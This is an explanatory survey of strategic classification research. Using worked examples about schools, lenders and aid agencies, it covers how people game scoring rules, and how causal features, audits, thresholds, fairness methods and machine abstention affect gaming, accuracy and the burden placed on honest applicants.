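Nobody can game a rule that depends only on things people can't change, but such a rule can't encourage anyone to study or pay off a debt either. Schools and lenders often want people to respond to a rule, as long as they do so by improving the quality it is meant to measure. A decision-maker can encourage this by changing how she weights the features or by checking whether they are true.

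### Studying, cheating and copying

The basic model of effort comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* A person has a fixed amount of effort, such as the hours in a week, and divides it among several activities. The decision-maker can't see the activities. She sees only the features they produce, and turns these into a score that the person wants to make as high as possible. If he puts effort *x*ⱼ into activity *j*, the value of feature *i* is

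*F*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(∑ⱼ *α*ⱼᵢ*x*ⱼ).

Here *α*ⱼᵢ is how much one hour of activity *j* contributes to feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ is an increasing function that allows for diminishing returns.

In their example, a teacher grades students on an exam and on homework. An hour of study adds 2 to both marks. An hour spent on ways to cheat in the exam adds 3 to the exam mark alone, and an hour spent looking up homework answers adds 3 to the homework mark alone. Studying is the slower way to raise either mark, but if marks rise in proportion to effort, matching an hour of study on both takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. The teacher can therefore make studying the best choice by giving enough weight to both marks. If the two weights add up to 1, an hour of study adds 2 to the grade, while an hour of cheating adds three times the exam's weight. Studying is the best choice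 as long as neither weight is above two thirds. If the exam counted for 80% of the grade, an hour of cheating would add 2.4, so students would cheat.

Now suppose that an hour of cheating or copying adds 5. A student can match an hour of study with 24 minutes of each and has 12 minutes left over. No choice of weights will get him to study. In general, the teacher can induce students to spend all their time studying only if

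*α*(study, exam)/*α*(cheat, exam) + *α*(study, homework)/*α*(copy, homework) ≥ 1.

The same test works for any activity. Kleinberg and Raghavan look for the mix of activities that raises every feature at least as much as one hour of that activity does, with the least total effort, which they call κ. It can't exceed 1, because the activity itself is one such mix. If κ is below 1, the person can always switch to the mix and have time left over, so he never chooses the activity. If κ equals 1, some weighted sum of the features makes the activity his best choice. To prove this, they treat the search for the least-effort mix as a linear program, whose dual has the weights as its unknowns. Solving the dual gives weights under which no other activity raises the weighted sum more per hour.

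A complicated scoring formula therefore can't encourage any behavior that a weighted sum couldn't. The amount of effort available and the diminishing returns affect which weights work, but not whether any do. The result holds only if raising at least one feature always improves the outcome, so it doesn't cover a rule that only sets a pass mark. A rule may be able to encourage either of two activities separately but not both together, because a third activity can replace a mixture of the two with less effort.

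In the model, the decision-maker decides which activities are desirable, and she may overlook some of the behavior her rule encourages. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks, who argues that families may avoid food stamps and public housing if a child-welfare risk score counts their past use of public services.

### Why past records are not enough

The teacher knows that studying produces learning and copying doesn't, but decision-makers often lack this kind of knowledge. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that favors applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better programmers, or better programmers may contribute more. If applicants respond by contributing more, their skill rises only in the first case.

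Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule *f* produces as the average change in the true label *Y* once people have responded:

*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* after the response] − E[*Y* before].

They say that the rule encourages improvement if *I*(*f*) is positive and gaming otherwise. Since *I*(*f*) is an average, a rule that encourages improvement by this definition may still lead some people to game it.

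They then prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement can also work out what causes what. Suppose the company had a method that, for any data and any cost function, either returned a rule with positive improvement or reported that none existed. It could give the method its own data and a cost function under which applicants can freely change their contributions but nothing else. If contributions build skill, a suitable rule exists and the method must find one. If skill instead leads to contributions, changing contributions can't raise skill, so the method must report that no rule exists. Either way, the company learns the causal direction. It could draw the whole causal graph by repeating this for every pair of directly linked variables.

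These directions generally can't be learned from past records alone, because both stories about programmers can fit the same data equally well. So no method that uses only those records can reliably produce such rules. The proof assumes that wherever a causal link exists, some change in the cause raises the effect on average. Miller and colleagues add that they haven't shown the problem to be computationally hard. The company could run an experiment, for instance by paying some randomly chosen programmers to contribute and then testing everyone's skill.

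Cost functions raise the same difficulty. Several papers assume that a change costs a person nothing unless it raises their true quality, and that it costs more the more it raises that quality. Miller and colleagues show that, in a linear model, anyone who had such a cost function could determine whether a feature is causal from just two of the function's values. Researchers who assume such a function are therefore assuming that they already know the causes.

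It would be natural to conclude that a rule should use only causal features, but this isn't always necessary. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, yet exams make people study. Miller and colleagues give a small model of this kind, which one can read as follows. Study raises knowledge one for one, knowledge raises the mark, and the student wants a high mark. Suppose that changing his study by *a* and his mark by *b* costs him

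½(1.25*a*² − 1.5*ab* + 1.25*b*²).

The middle term makes it easier to raise both together than to raise the mark alone. His best response is to study 0.75 units more and raise his mark by 1.25, so his knowledge rises by 0.75. If the middle term had a plus sign, he would study 0.75 units less and fake the mark. The rule and the causal graph are the same in both cases, so the decision-maker has to know how hard each combination of changes is for people, as well as what causes what.

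### Rules that allow for improvement

Causal features have a further advantage when the decision-maker doesn't know how hard people will try. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, consider a lender who can see applicants' income and education. Income helps people repay, while education predicts repayment only because family background, which the lender can't see, affects both education and repayment.

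Suppose, with invented numbers, that a borrower repays if his income plus help from his family comes to at least £30,000, and that families give either nothing or £10,000. Applicants who earn between £20,000 and £30,000 are the uncertain cases. If the lender ignores education and requires an income of £30,000, and applicants are willing to raise their income by up to £10,000, everyone who starts at £20,000 or more gets the loan and repays it. Those who start lower don't try to reach the threshold, and they would not have repaid. The lender makes no mistakes, and she would still make none if applicants were willing to do more, because anyone who really earns £30,000 will repay.

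If the lender also gave points for education, an applicant on £22,000 with no family help might take a course instead of finding better-paid work, then get the loan and default. In simulations by Góis and colleagues, as people became willing to make more effort, the most accurate rule gave less weight to the non-causal feature and eventually ignored it.

The guarantee holds only if everyone in the uncertain range can get out of it with an effort they find acceptable, which Góis and colleagues list as a limitation. Few people on £22,000 could raise their income by £8,000 to get a loan. If applicants would raise their income by at most £7,000, the lender would wrongly reject those with family help who started between £20,000 and £23,000.

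The outcome often stays uncertain at every level of income. Dropping education then discards useful information, but Góis and colleagues prove that it also limits the loss after people respond, whereas a rule that uses every feature has no such limit. They measure loss with cross-entropy, which grows without bound as a model becomes more confident in wrong predictions, so the result doesn't mean that the rule using every feature necessarily makes more wrong decisions.

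Applicants may also gain when a lender starts to account for gaming. Under the assumptions of Góis and colleagues, this change makes applicants worse off on average if they care only about getting the loan. But someone who gets a home loan by gaming may default and lose the home. If that loss is large enough, applicants can be better off under the stricter rule, because some improve instead of gaming and others avoid loans they couldn't have repaid. In one of their examples, this happens even when the loss from default is smaller than the value of the loan.

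*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* assumes that people who change their features will succeed as often as people who had those features all along. It doesn't sort features into causal and non-causal ones, but this is itself a strong causal assumption, and it would be false for people who buy books and don't read them.

Where the assumption holds, the choice of threshold can affect how many applicants become qualified. Suppose the school scores how well prepared applicants are instead of counting books. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, everyone with at least 50 points succeeds, and applicants will study enough to add up to 20 points. If the school sets its threshold at 50, those who started with 30 to 50 points study until they reach 50 and then succeed, so the school makes no mistakes. It also makes no mistakes with a threshold of 70, but then the applicants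 who study more are those who started with 50 to 70 points and would have succeeded anyway. A school that mistakes improvement for gaming might choose 70, and it would miss the chance to make 20% of its applicants qualified even though its decisions were accurate.

The paper proves two results for rules that use one feature, when the success rate rises steadily with that feature. First, the most accurate threshold is at least as high as the one that ignores people's responses and no higher than the one that treats them all as gaming. Second, treating every response as gaming is at least as accurate as ignoring responses, and the paper recommends doing so when the decision-maker can't estimate how much people improve. As the school's example shows, that advice is safe only if accuracy is the sole goal.

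The paper tested four methods on census data about income, with simulated responses. The last one comes from earlier work with a different model of improvement, so the comparison isn't quite like for like:

| Method | People who changed their features | People who became qualified | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 4,091 | 1,330 | 40.6% |
| Treats all responses as gaming | 794 | 725 | 19.5% |
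| Allows for improvement | 2,640 | 2,310 | 6.4% |
| Assumes the same possible improvements whatever the rule | 135 | 85 | 36.1% |

On law school data, however, the method that treats all responses as gaming had an error of about 30%, against 5% for the method that ignores responses. The theorem compares the best possible rules of each kind, which training may not find. Also, the paper's own assumption determined who became qualified in the simulation, so the simulation can't show that real people would improve this much.

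### The price of a fake

*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) shows that a series of tests in which the machine may abstain can make honest effort worthwhile where a single test can't. A decision-maker can also audit what people report.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let a lender choose a linear rule together with a detection probability for each feature that people can fake. She also chooses the penalty. The price of a fake is then

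cost of making it + probability of detection × what the applicant loses if caught.

In their example, getting the loan is worth 1 to an applicant and getting caught is worth −1, so a caught applicant ends up 2 worse off than an accepted one. He falls short of the threshold and can close the gap in four ways:

| Way to reach the threshold | Cost before audits | Price at 5% detection | Price at 40% detection |
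|---|---|---|---|
| Earn a credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise his income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake his income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake his assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The applicant fakes his assets when the chance of detection is 5% and earns the credential when it is 40%, but the lender doesn't need to go that high. Before audits, faking assets saves him 0.4 compared with earning the credential, and a 20% chance of losing 2 cancels that saving. Faking income saves him 0.3, so a 15% chance is enough. The lender has to cover both features, because if she raises detection to 20% for assets and leaves it at 5% for income, he fakes his income instead, at an expected cost of 0.4.

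Audits lead to improvement here only because at least one honest way to reach the threshold costs less than the loan is worth. An applicant who no longer dared to fake would give up if earning the credential and raising his income each cost 1.2.

Two groups with identical costs, judged by the same rule, may therefore behave differently if one institution checks more often or punishes more severely. A lender who can check applicants can keep using a feature that some of them fake, whereas she would have to drop it if she could change only the rule. Checks are especially useful when an institution can't raise its threshold any further. The school that wanted families with at least 90 books couldn't ask for more than 100, so it wrongly admitted 10% of families. If those families had been lying about their books instead of buying them, checks could have prevented that error.

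Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that applicants know how likely a lie is to be detected, and that a large lie is no easier to detect than a small one. If large lies were easier to detect, an applicant might tell several small ones instead. They tested variations on simulated populations but have no data on real applicants.

### Whom to check, and what

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) is an earlier study of which people to audit. Its example is an agency that prioritizes households for homeless services. The agency has government records on each household but relies on applicants to report things like past drug use. Lying takes no effort in the model, so without audits the agency can keep applicants truthful only by ignoring everything they report.

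Suppose the agency helps everyone whose score passes a threshold but can audit only a limited number of reports. Estornell and colleagues prove that it should audit all suspicious reports with equal probability. A report is suspicious if it passes the threshold but a truthful report from someone with the same records might not. Every successful lie earns the same help, so if the agency audited some suspicious reports less often, people would choose the lies it audited least. If a caught liar loses the help and pays a fine worth *c* times as much, people gain nothing on average by lying once the probability of an audit reaches 1/(1 + *c*). That is one half for a fine equal to the value of the help and one fifth for a fine four times as large, though a homeless household could hardly pay the larger fine.

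The policy is simple to state, but working out which reports must be true can be NP-hard. Determining whether any audit policy would make everyone truthful is harder still, even with only two applicants.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti describe a caught misreport in this model as merely corrected, which overlooks the fine. They are right, though, that the agency can't choose the penalty. They also discuss *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (2023), in which people can either lie or make a real change, and the decision-maker may do better by spending part of the audit budget on subsidies for real change. In a third model, by Asunur Cezar and two co-authors (2020), a firm designs its classifier and may verify information from two types of people with different costs of faking. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add a separate detection rate for each feature.

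Choosing these rates is hard when people can fake more than one thing and the decision-maker has a fixed capacity for checks. Suppose a lender can check only three of seven documents often enough to deter fakes. Each applicant can fake either of two documents, so she must check both to deter him. Six kinds of applicant are equally common, with the pairs AB, AC, BC, DE, DF and DG. Document D appears in the most pairs, but if she checks D, A and B, she deters only the applicants with AB. If she checks A, B and C, she deters three kinds. With many documents, this becomes the problem of finding the *k* points in a network with the most connections among them, where the points are documents and the connections are applicants' pairs. That problem is NP-hard.

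The problem is hard because the lender's capacity for checks is fixed. If she could buy as many checks as she liked at a constant price, a fast algorithm would find the allocation that gives her the most deterrence for her money. An exact solution is also practical when only a few features need checking.

### Why more auditing can make things worse

Audits sometimes flag honest people. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified, and the other half can get a loan only by faking a document at a cost of 0.2. As before, the loan is worth 1 and a caught applicant is 2 worse off than an accepted one. For every ten percentage points added to the detection rate, the lender wrongly flags another 1% of honest applicants.

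Faking stops being worthwhile once the lender detects 40% of fakes. Just below that rate, she decides about 68% of cases correctly, because every unqualified applicant fakes and most of them get through. At 40%, none of them fakes, and she decides 98% of cases correctly. Raising detection to 80% deters no one else, but it flags twice as many honest applicants and lowers her accuracy to 96%. If the penalties were severe enough, qualified people would stop applying.

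In practice, people differ in how much they lose if caught. A single detection rate deters those with the most to lose first, and raising the rate until it deters everyone may cost too much. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore point out that an audit policy hasn't necessarily failed if some gaming remains.

Applicants respond to the chance of being caught multiplied by what they would lose, so a lender can deter the same fakes with frequent checks and mild penalties or with rare checks and harsh ones. Checks cost her money and lead her to reject some good borrowers, while a harsher penalty costs her nothing in this model, so she prefers the harshest penalty the law allows and as few checks as possible. A social planner, who also counts the harm to people wrongly accused, may prefer more checks and milder penalties, especially if false accusations fell mostly on certain groups.

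Suppose faking saves an applicant 0.4, checking everyone would cost the lender 0.05 per applicant, and the law caps the loss at 8. The other numbers stay the same. The lender sets the loss at 8 and detection at 5%. If the harm to a wrongly accused person is half the square of the loss, the planner sets the loss at 2 and detection at 20%. The lender's choice leads to false accusations against 0.25% of applicants, compared with 1% under the planner's, but each does sixteen times as much harm, so the total harm is four times as large.

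The planner and the lender disagree because harm is assumed to grow faster than the penalty. If harm grew only in proportion to the penalty, both mixes of checks and penalties would do the same total harm, and the planner would agree with the lender. If harm grows as the square of the penalty, the planner's best penalty doesn't depend on how much people save by faking. If that saving doubled to 0.8, she would check twice as often and keep the penalty the same.

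## Who bears the cost of a rule that resists gaming?

Audits can harm honest applicants through false accusations, and a higher threshold makes some qualified people spend effort or money to reach it. The decision-maker's accuracy doesn't measure that burden.

### Accuracy and social burden

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure the cost to qualified people by the social burden of a rule *f*:

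*B*(*f*) = E[min *c*(*x*, *x*′) | *y* = 1], with the minimum over all *x*′ that *f* accepts.

This measure averages the lowest cost that each qualified person (*y* = 1) would incur to reach features that the rule accepts. It includes people who would give up rather than incur that cost, so it doesn't depend on anyone responding as the model predicts. It leaves out unqualified people because acceptance may harm them, as when a borrower gets a loan and then defaults.

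If admission to the school that counts books is worth 2, the burden is 0 with a threshold of 50 and 0.4 with a threshold of 70. With a threshold of 60, a fifth of the qualified families must buy an average of five books each at 0.1 per book, so the burden is 0.2 × 5 × 0.1 = 0.1.

| Threshold | Families wrongly admitted | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 50 books | 20% | 0 |
| 60 books | 10% | 0.1 |
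| 70 books | 0% | 0.4 |

Each increase of ten books removes half of the original error, but the second adds three times as much burden as the first because more qualified families have to buy books, and those who already had to buy some must buy more.

Milli and colleagues prove that accuracy and burden conflict whenever a change requires more of people the more it raises their probability of success, and nothing if it doesn't raise it. Every rule then has the same effect as some threshold on that probability. As the threshold rises above the one that would be best without gaming, accuracy increases up to a point and then falls, while the burden never falls. Any threshold more accurate than the original therefore has a higher burden.

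Milli and colleagues argue that the right threshold usually lies somewhere between the one that ignores gaming and the most accurate one. The school that refitted its rule every year stopped at about 60 books. That threshold imposes a quarter of the burden of a threshold of 70, though it looked like a failure when only accuracy counted. They also suggest raising a threshold gradually, since people need time to learn how to game a new rule.

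### When one group pays more

The burden may fall mainly on one group. Milli and colleagues call the difference between two groups' burdens the social gap, and describe two sources of it. First, qualified members of one group may start with features that look worse. For example, an employer who counts grammatical errors to find careless applicants will give lower scores to careful applicants who aren't native speakers. Second, the same change may cost one group more. If two groups start with the same features but every change costs the second group twice as much, its burden is twice as large. In both cases, under mild conditions on costs, raising the threshold widens the gap.

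They illustrated this with 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Among borrowers who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. The researchers assumed a fixed cost for each added point and calculated the social gap at every threshold. The gap grew as the threshold rose, and grew faster when they assumed that each point cost Black applicants more. Because the experiment used real scores but assumed costs, it shows that qualified borrowers start from unequal positions but doesn't measure what raising a score actually costs them.

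Unequal costs also affect who gets in. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies a decision-maker who must apply one rule to two groups, as anti-discrimination law often requires. In the school example, a book might cost half of the families 0.1, as before, and the other half 0.2, perhaps because the same price matters more to a family with less money. In both groups, families are spread evenly between 0 and 100 books and qualify at 50. The advantaged families will buy up to 20 books and the disadvantaged ones up to 10, so the school would need a threshold of 70 for the first group and 60 for the second.

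| Threshold | Advantaged families wrongly admitted | Disadvantaged families wrongly rejected | All families misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 books | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 65 books | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 70 books | 0% | 10% | 5% |

Any threshold outside this range produces more mistakes. Within it, the school can only choose between admitting unqualified advantaged families and rejecting qualified disadvantaged ones. Hu and colleagues prove that the mistakes always follow this pattern, however the decision-maker weighs the two kinds of error, assuming that features good enough to qualify an advantaged person would also qualify a disadvantaged one. This assumption seems reasonable for a test score that coaching can raise, but it wouldn't hold everywhere.

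The school is indifferent between these thresholds only because each book costs a family the same amount. Suppose instead that each further book cost more than the last, with the groups' costs still in proportion. The threshold that classified everyone in the advantaged group correctly would no longer be 70 books, but it would still be the most accurate one overall, and all its mistakes would fall on the disadvantaged group.

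### How a subsidy can backfire

Unequal costs cause these mistakes, so the school might help disadvantaged families pay for books. Hu and colleagues show that this can leave both groups worse off. Say the school starts with a threshold of 60, which rejects no qualified family, and then offers to pay half of the disadvantaged families' costs. Everyone now pays 0.1 a book, so a threshold of 70 classifies everyone in both groups correctly. The school will raise the threshold if it values accuracy enough to cover the expense.

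| Family | Threshold 60, no subsidy | Threshold 70, with subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged, 55 books | spends 1.0, gets in | spends 1.5, gets in |
| Disadvantaged, 65 books | spends nothing, gets in | spends 0.5, gets in |
| Advantaged, 45 books | spends 1.5, gets in | doesn't get in |
| Advantaged, 55 books | spends 0.5, gets in | spends 1.5, gets in |

No family in either group gains from the subsidy. The school chooses each threshold so that a disadvantaged family with exactly 50 books would have to spend 2, the full value of admission. The subsidy makes a head start worth less, because each book beyond 50 saves a family only 0.1 instead of 0.2.

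In Hu and colleagues' main example, some disadvantaged people who were previously accepted are even rejected. The decision-maker pays about 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises her threshold from 0.398 to 0.546 on a scale from 0 to 1. She previously classified everyone in the group correctly, but now wrongly rejects members who started between 0.30 and 0.348.

The result depends on the earlier threshold. If the school had started at 70, the same subsidy would have let in the disadvantaged families with 50 to 60 books and saved money for those with 60 to 70, without affecting the advantaged group. Hu and colleagues add that a conscientious decision-maker can avoid the harm by continuing to classify people as before. But if the school kept its threshold at 60 and paid the subsidy, disadvantaged families with 40 to 50 books would get in too, and the school's error would double to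 10%.

*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion about subsidies for recourse, a way for rejected people to get a better decision. In its model, a subsidy reduces everyone's costs by the same proportion. Once the subsidy is large enough, raising it further narrows the gap between groups in how many people use recourse.

Both groups and the school may even be better off if nobody could change their features. With a threshold of 65 and no subsidy, advantaged families gain an average of 0.9 after paying for books, and disadvantaged families gain an average of 0.8. If nobody could buy books, the school could set the threshold at 50 and make no mistakes, and each group would gain an average of 1. Some advantaged families would lose a place they now get by gaming, but their group would save more on books than it lost.

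### Rules designed to be fair

Fairness methods for ordinary classifiers usually equalize some error rate. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that this doesn't necessarily equalize the burden of getting accepted. A rule might reject one in ten qualified people in each of two groups, but the rejected people in one group might need one more point to pass while those in the other might need ten. The paper proposes minimizing the burden on the worst-off group.

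*Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) instead minimizes the highest error rate in any group after people respond. Its algorithm is fast when costs are separable and there are only a few groups. For the school with two groups, this standard selects a threshold of 65, where each group has an error rate of 5%, but the errors give places to advantaged families and take them from disadvantaged ones. The paper also describes a method by Vijay Keswani and Elisa Celis that maximizes accuracy subject to a limit on the social gap. Both methods are reasonable, but if the school used the second and limited the gap to 0.1, it would have to choose a threshold of 60 instead of 65.

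Diana and colleagues also cite work showing that gaming can make a rule designed to be fair less fair than one designed only for accuracy. This could happen if the fair rule relied more on a feature that the advantaged group can change easily. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, suggest publishing a list of possible fairness requirements without revealing which one applies. In their simulations, this gave a smaller gap in acceptance rates than full disclosure and accepted more qualified people than full secrecy. But the simulated applicants applied up to forty times and learned the true requirement from the results. Lv and colleagues prove that applicants' beliefs converge on it, so the advantage over disclosure may not last. In one set of tests, the gap grew from 0.170 after five rounds to 0.188 after forty.

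Individual fairness compares people rather than groups and requires similar people to get similar treatment. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, no fixed threshold can meet this requirement when people respond strategically. At a threshold of 70, a family with 51 books spends 1.9 and gets in, while a family with 49 spends nothing and doesn't get in. Both the decision and the cost jump at 50 books, however similar the families on either side are.

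They propose setting the threshold by lottery. If the school draws a number between 60 and 80 and announces it before families respond, a family with 40 books has no chance of admission, one with 50 has an even chance and one with 60 is certain to get in. Between 40 and 60, each extra book adds five percentage points to a family's chance. The school now misjudges 5% of families on average, whereas it misjudged none with a fixed threshold of 70. Zuo and Khalili cap the probability that the threshold falls in any narrow range, then use linear programming to find the most accurate lottery within that cap.

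On simulated applicants drawn from real credit-score distributions, the lottery reduced Zuo and Khalili's measure of unfairness from 4.42 to 0.10. The measure is the largest difference between two people's chances of acceptance, divided by the distance between their features. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On law school data, even the mildest lottery they tested reduced the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.587. The credit lottery left the gap in acceptance rates between Black and white applicants at about 0.355. Zuo and Khalili can reduce that gap too, but only by using a separate lottery for each group, which the law may not allow. A lottery also doesn't help two similar families when one is accepted and the other rejected, since it only made their chances similar beforehand.

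All these methods treat each person's response as independent of other people's. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) drops that assumption and lets people imitate others with similar features.

### A few lenders and many borrowers

The number of institutions can also affect the burden on qualified people. *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2026) models lenders who choose a medium or a high threshold. Good borrowers can stay as they are or make a costly change, and bad borrowers can fake improvement or actually improve. Lenders and borrowers copy successful strategies, as in the same researchers' earlier model, and occasionally switch strategies at random.

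With 100 lenders, 100 good borrowers and 100 bad ones, lenders nearly always ended up with high thresholds if a medium threshold couldn't detect fakes, and good borrowers paid to meet them. If a medium threshold could detect fakes, lenders nearly always chose it, good borrowers paid nothing and bad ones improved. But when Couto and colleagues reduced the number of lenders to ten and used 290 borrowers, half good and half bad, lenders still ended up with high thresholds about 14% of the time, even though they could detect every fake. Accuracy barely changed, so lenders looking only at their error rates would not notice the difference.

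This happens because a high threshold can spread by chance more easily among ten lenders than among a hundred. Once all of them use it, good borrowers soon start paying to meet it. But having fewer lenders isn't always worse, because chance can also end a costly period. When medium thresholds couldn't detect fakes and 80% of borrowers were good, the costly outcome was most common with about 30 lenders. The model has only two thresholds and invented payoffs, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many lenders a real market needs.

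### The victims of a rule that ignores gaming

A decision-maker accused of burdening honest people can reply that ignoring gaming harms them too. Milli and colleagues give the example of an organization distributing aid after a disaster. People who need aid may find it very hard to change their features, so a strict rule would hurt them. But others who game a lenient rule use up aid that should have gone to those in need.

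The same thing happens if the school has places for only half of the families and draws lots when too many reach the threshold. If every family again pays 0.1 a book and the threshold is 50, families who started with about 35 to 50 books buy enough to reach it. Those with fewer don't try, because admission is no longer certain. About 65 families in every hundred then compete for 50 places, and nearly a quarter of the qualified ones miss out. The social burden is still 0, because it counts only the cost of reaching the threshold. But a place is worth 2, so the average qualified family loses about 0.47.

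With a threshold of 70, all qualified families get places and no others do, but the qualified families lose 0.4 on average. With a threshold of 60, some qualified families miss out and some have to buy books, but their average loss falls to about 0.36. Qualified families therefore do best on average when the threshold is set with gaming in mind but not high enough to prevent all of it. Milli and colleagues likewise recommend an intermediate threshold for the aid organization.

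A rule that ignores gaming also treats groups unequally. When books cost disadvantaged families twice as much and places are unlimited, a threshold of 50 wrongly admits 20% of advantaged families but only 10% of disadvantaged ones. If places were scarce, many of the qualified families who missed out would lose their places to people who could game the rule more cheaply.

The reply is weaker when places aren't scarce. A lender with plenty of money can approve someone who games her rule without refusing anyone else, although she may charge all her borrowers more to cover the defaults.

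## How do the people judged respond when a machine can pass them to a human?

If a lender's machine can leave an application undecided, applicants have a third possible result besides a loan and a refusal. They may aim for this result or avoid it, depending on whether undecided applications lapse or go to a loan officer, and on how lenient the officer is.

### When an undecided case is worth nothing

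Alkarmi and colleagues study applications that lapse. The decision-maker publishes a classifier *f*, which is 1 for features it accepts and 0 for the rest, and an abstention function *r*, which is 1 where the machine decides and 0 where it abstains. A decision subject with true features *x* who shows features *z* gets

*f*(*z*)*r*(*z*) − *γ* · dist(*z*, *x*).

Here dist is how far he has moved, and *γ* sets how much moving reduces his payoff. He gains 1 if the machine decides his case and accepts him, and nothing otherwise, so he will accept a loss of at most 1 from moving. Every move counts as gaming because moving doesn't change his true label *y*.

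If *x̂* stands for the features he ends up showing, the decision-maker's expected loss is

*L*(*f*, *r*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*x̂*), *y*)*r*(*x̂*) + *c*(1 − *r*(*x̂*))].

The loss ℓ is 0 for a correct decision and at most 1 for a mistake, and each abstention incurs a penalty *c* between 0 and 1.

Alkarmi and colleagues prove that, for any fixed classifier, the best abstention function never leaves the decision-maker worse off than having none. The proof takes three steps:

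1. One of the functions she could choose has *r* = 1 everywhere, so that the machine never abstains.
2. Decision subjects then face the same payoffs as they would if abstention didn't exist. They respond in the same way, and her loss is the same.
3. The best function does at least as well as any other, including this one.

The argument applies only to the best function. A decision-maker who misjudges how far people will move may choose a worse function and end up worse off.

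They then work out a case in which features are spread evenly between −2 and 2 and everyone above 0 is qualified. The machine accepts from 0 upward, a mistake costs 1, and the cost of moving grows with the square of the distance. The farthest anyone will move is *K* = 1/√*γ*. The machine abstains on features within *T* of 0, and the decision-maker chooses *T*. The table below gives the results for an abstention cost of 0.3, with the last column averaged over the whole population.

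| Farthest move (*K*) | Machine abstains between | Loss | Distance moved by unqualified people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | −1 and 1 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 3 | never | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 and 2 | 0.325 | 0.625 |

When *K* is 1 and the machine never abstains, everyone between −1 and 0 moves up to 0 and is accepted, so the machine is wrong about a quarter of the population. If it abstains between −1 and 1, a person has to show at least 1 to be accepted. Qualified people between 0 and 1 can reach 1, but unqualified people can't, so they stay where they are. The machine abstains on the quarter of the population between −1 and 0, for a loss of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075.

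Abstaining is worthwhile here because its penalty is less than 0.5. Near the best value of *T*, widening the band slightly on both sides prevents one wrong acceptance for every two abstentions it adds.

When *K* is 3, the abstention band can't stop every unqualified person from gaming the rule. The band extends to 2, the highest feature value, but anyone above −1 will still move that far. The share of the population that is unqualified and games the rule falls from half to a quarter, but each of these people moves 2.5 on average instead of 1. Abstention therefore makes the decisions more accurate but increases the total amount of gaming.

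The improvement leaves some qualified people worse off even when *K* is 1. None of them had to move without abstention, but with it those between 0 and 1 move up to 1. Averaged over the population, they move a distance of 0.125, which exactly equals the reduction in how far unqualified people move.

### Would a higher threshold do as well?

Alkarmi and colleagues keep the classifier's threshold at 0, which makes abstention look better than it is. When *K* is 1, the decision-maker could move the threshold to 1 and never abstain. Everyone above 0 would move up to 1 if necessary and be accepted, nobody below 0 would try, and her loss would be zero instead of 0.075. This is the same correction as the school's move from 50 books to 70. When *K* is 3, a threshold of 2 gives a loss of 0.25, also lower than the 0.325 she gets by abstaining.

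She could even get a loss of zero at *K* = 1 without moving the threshold, by abstaining only between 0 and 1. Nobody would end up there, so the machine would never abstain. The 0.075 comes from forcing the band to be symmetric, which makes the machine abstain on people it could safely reject. Alkarmi and colleagues' second theorem is consistent with this. It shows that, among the features the classifier rejects, the decision-maker can abstain exactly where she would if nobody gamed. In this example, she would have no reason to abstain at all if nobody gamed.

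Abstention is useful in its own right when labels are uncertain. Suppose that people who start between −0.2 and 0.2 are equally likely to be qualified or not, and that *K* is still 1. The decision-maker could set the threshold at 1.2, so that everyone above 0.2 gets in, and abstain on features between −0.2 and 0.2. People in that range stay put because reaching 1.2 isn't worth it to them. Her loss is 0.3 for each person she abstains on, whereas accepting or rejecting them would give an average loss of 0.5.

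In simulations with noisy labels, Alkarmi and colleagues find that abstention reduces the harm from gaming most when changing one's features is neither almost effortless nor prohibitively difficult. They again compare against a classifier with its threshold at 0, so a higher threshold might have achieved some of the same reduction.

### Aiming for the expert

Many systems send undecided cases to an expert, who may accept them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's features are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The machine accepts people at 0.6 or above, rejects those below 0.4 and sends everyone in between to an expert, who accepts 60% of them. A person gains 1 from being accepted and loses 4 for each unit they move their feature.

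If nobody moved, the expert would see 20% of applicants. But reaching the band gives someone below it a 60% chance of acceptance, so he moves up if he is within 0.6/4 = 0.15 of the band. Someone already in the band can make acceptance certain by moving up to 0.6. That raises his chance by 0.4, so he moves if he is within 0.4/4 = 0.1 of 0.6.

| Starts at | What he does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
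| 0 to 0.25 | stays | machine rejects |
| 0.25 to 0.4 | moves to 0.4 | expert |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | stays | expert |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | moves to 0.6 | machine accepts |
| 0.6 to 1 | stays | machine accepts |

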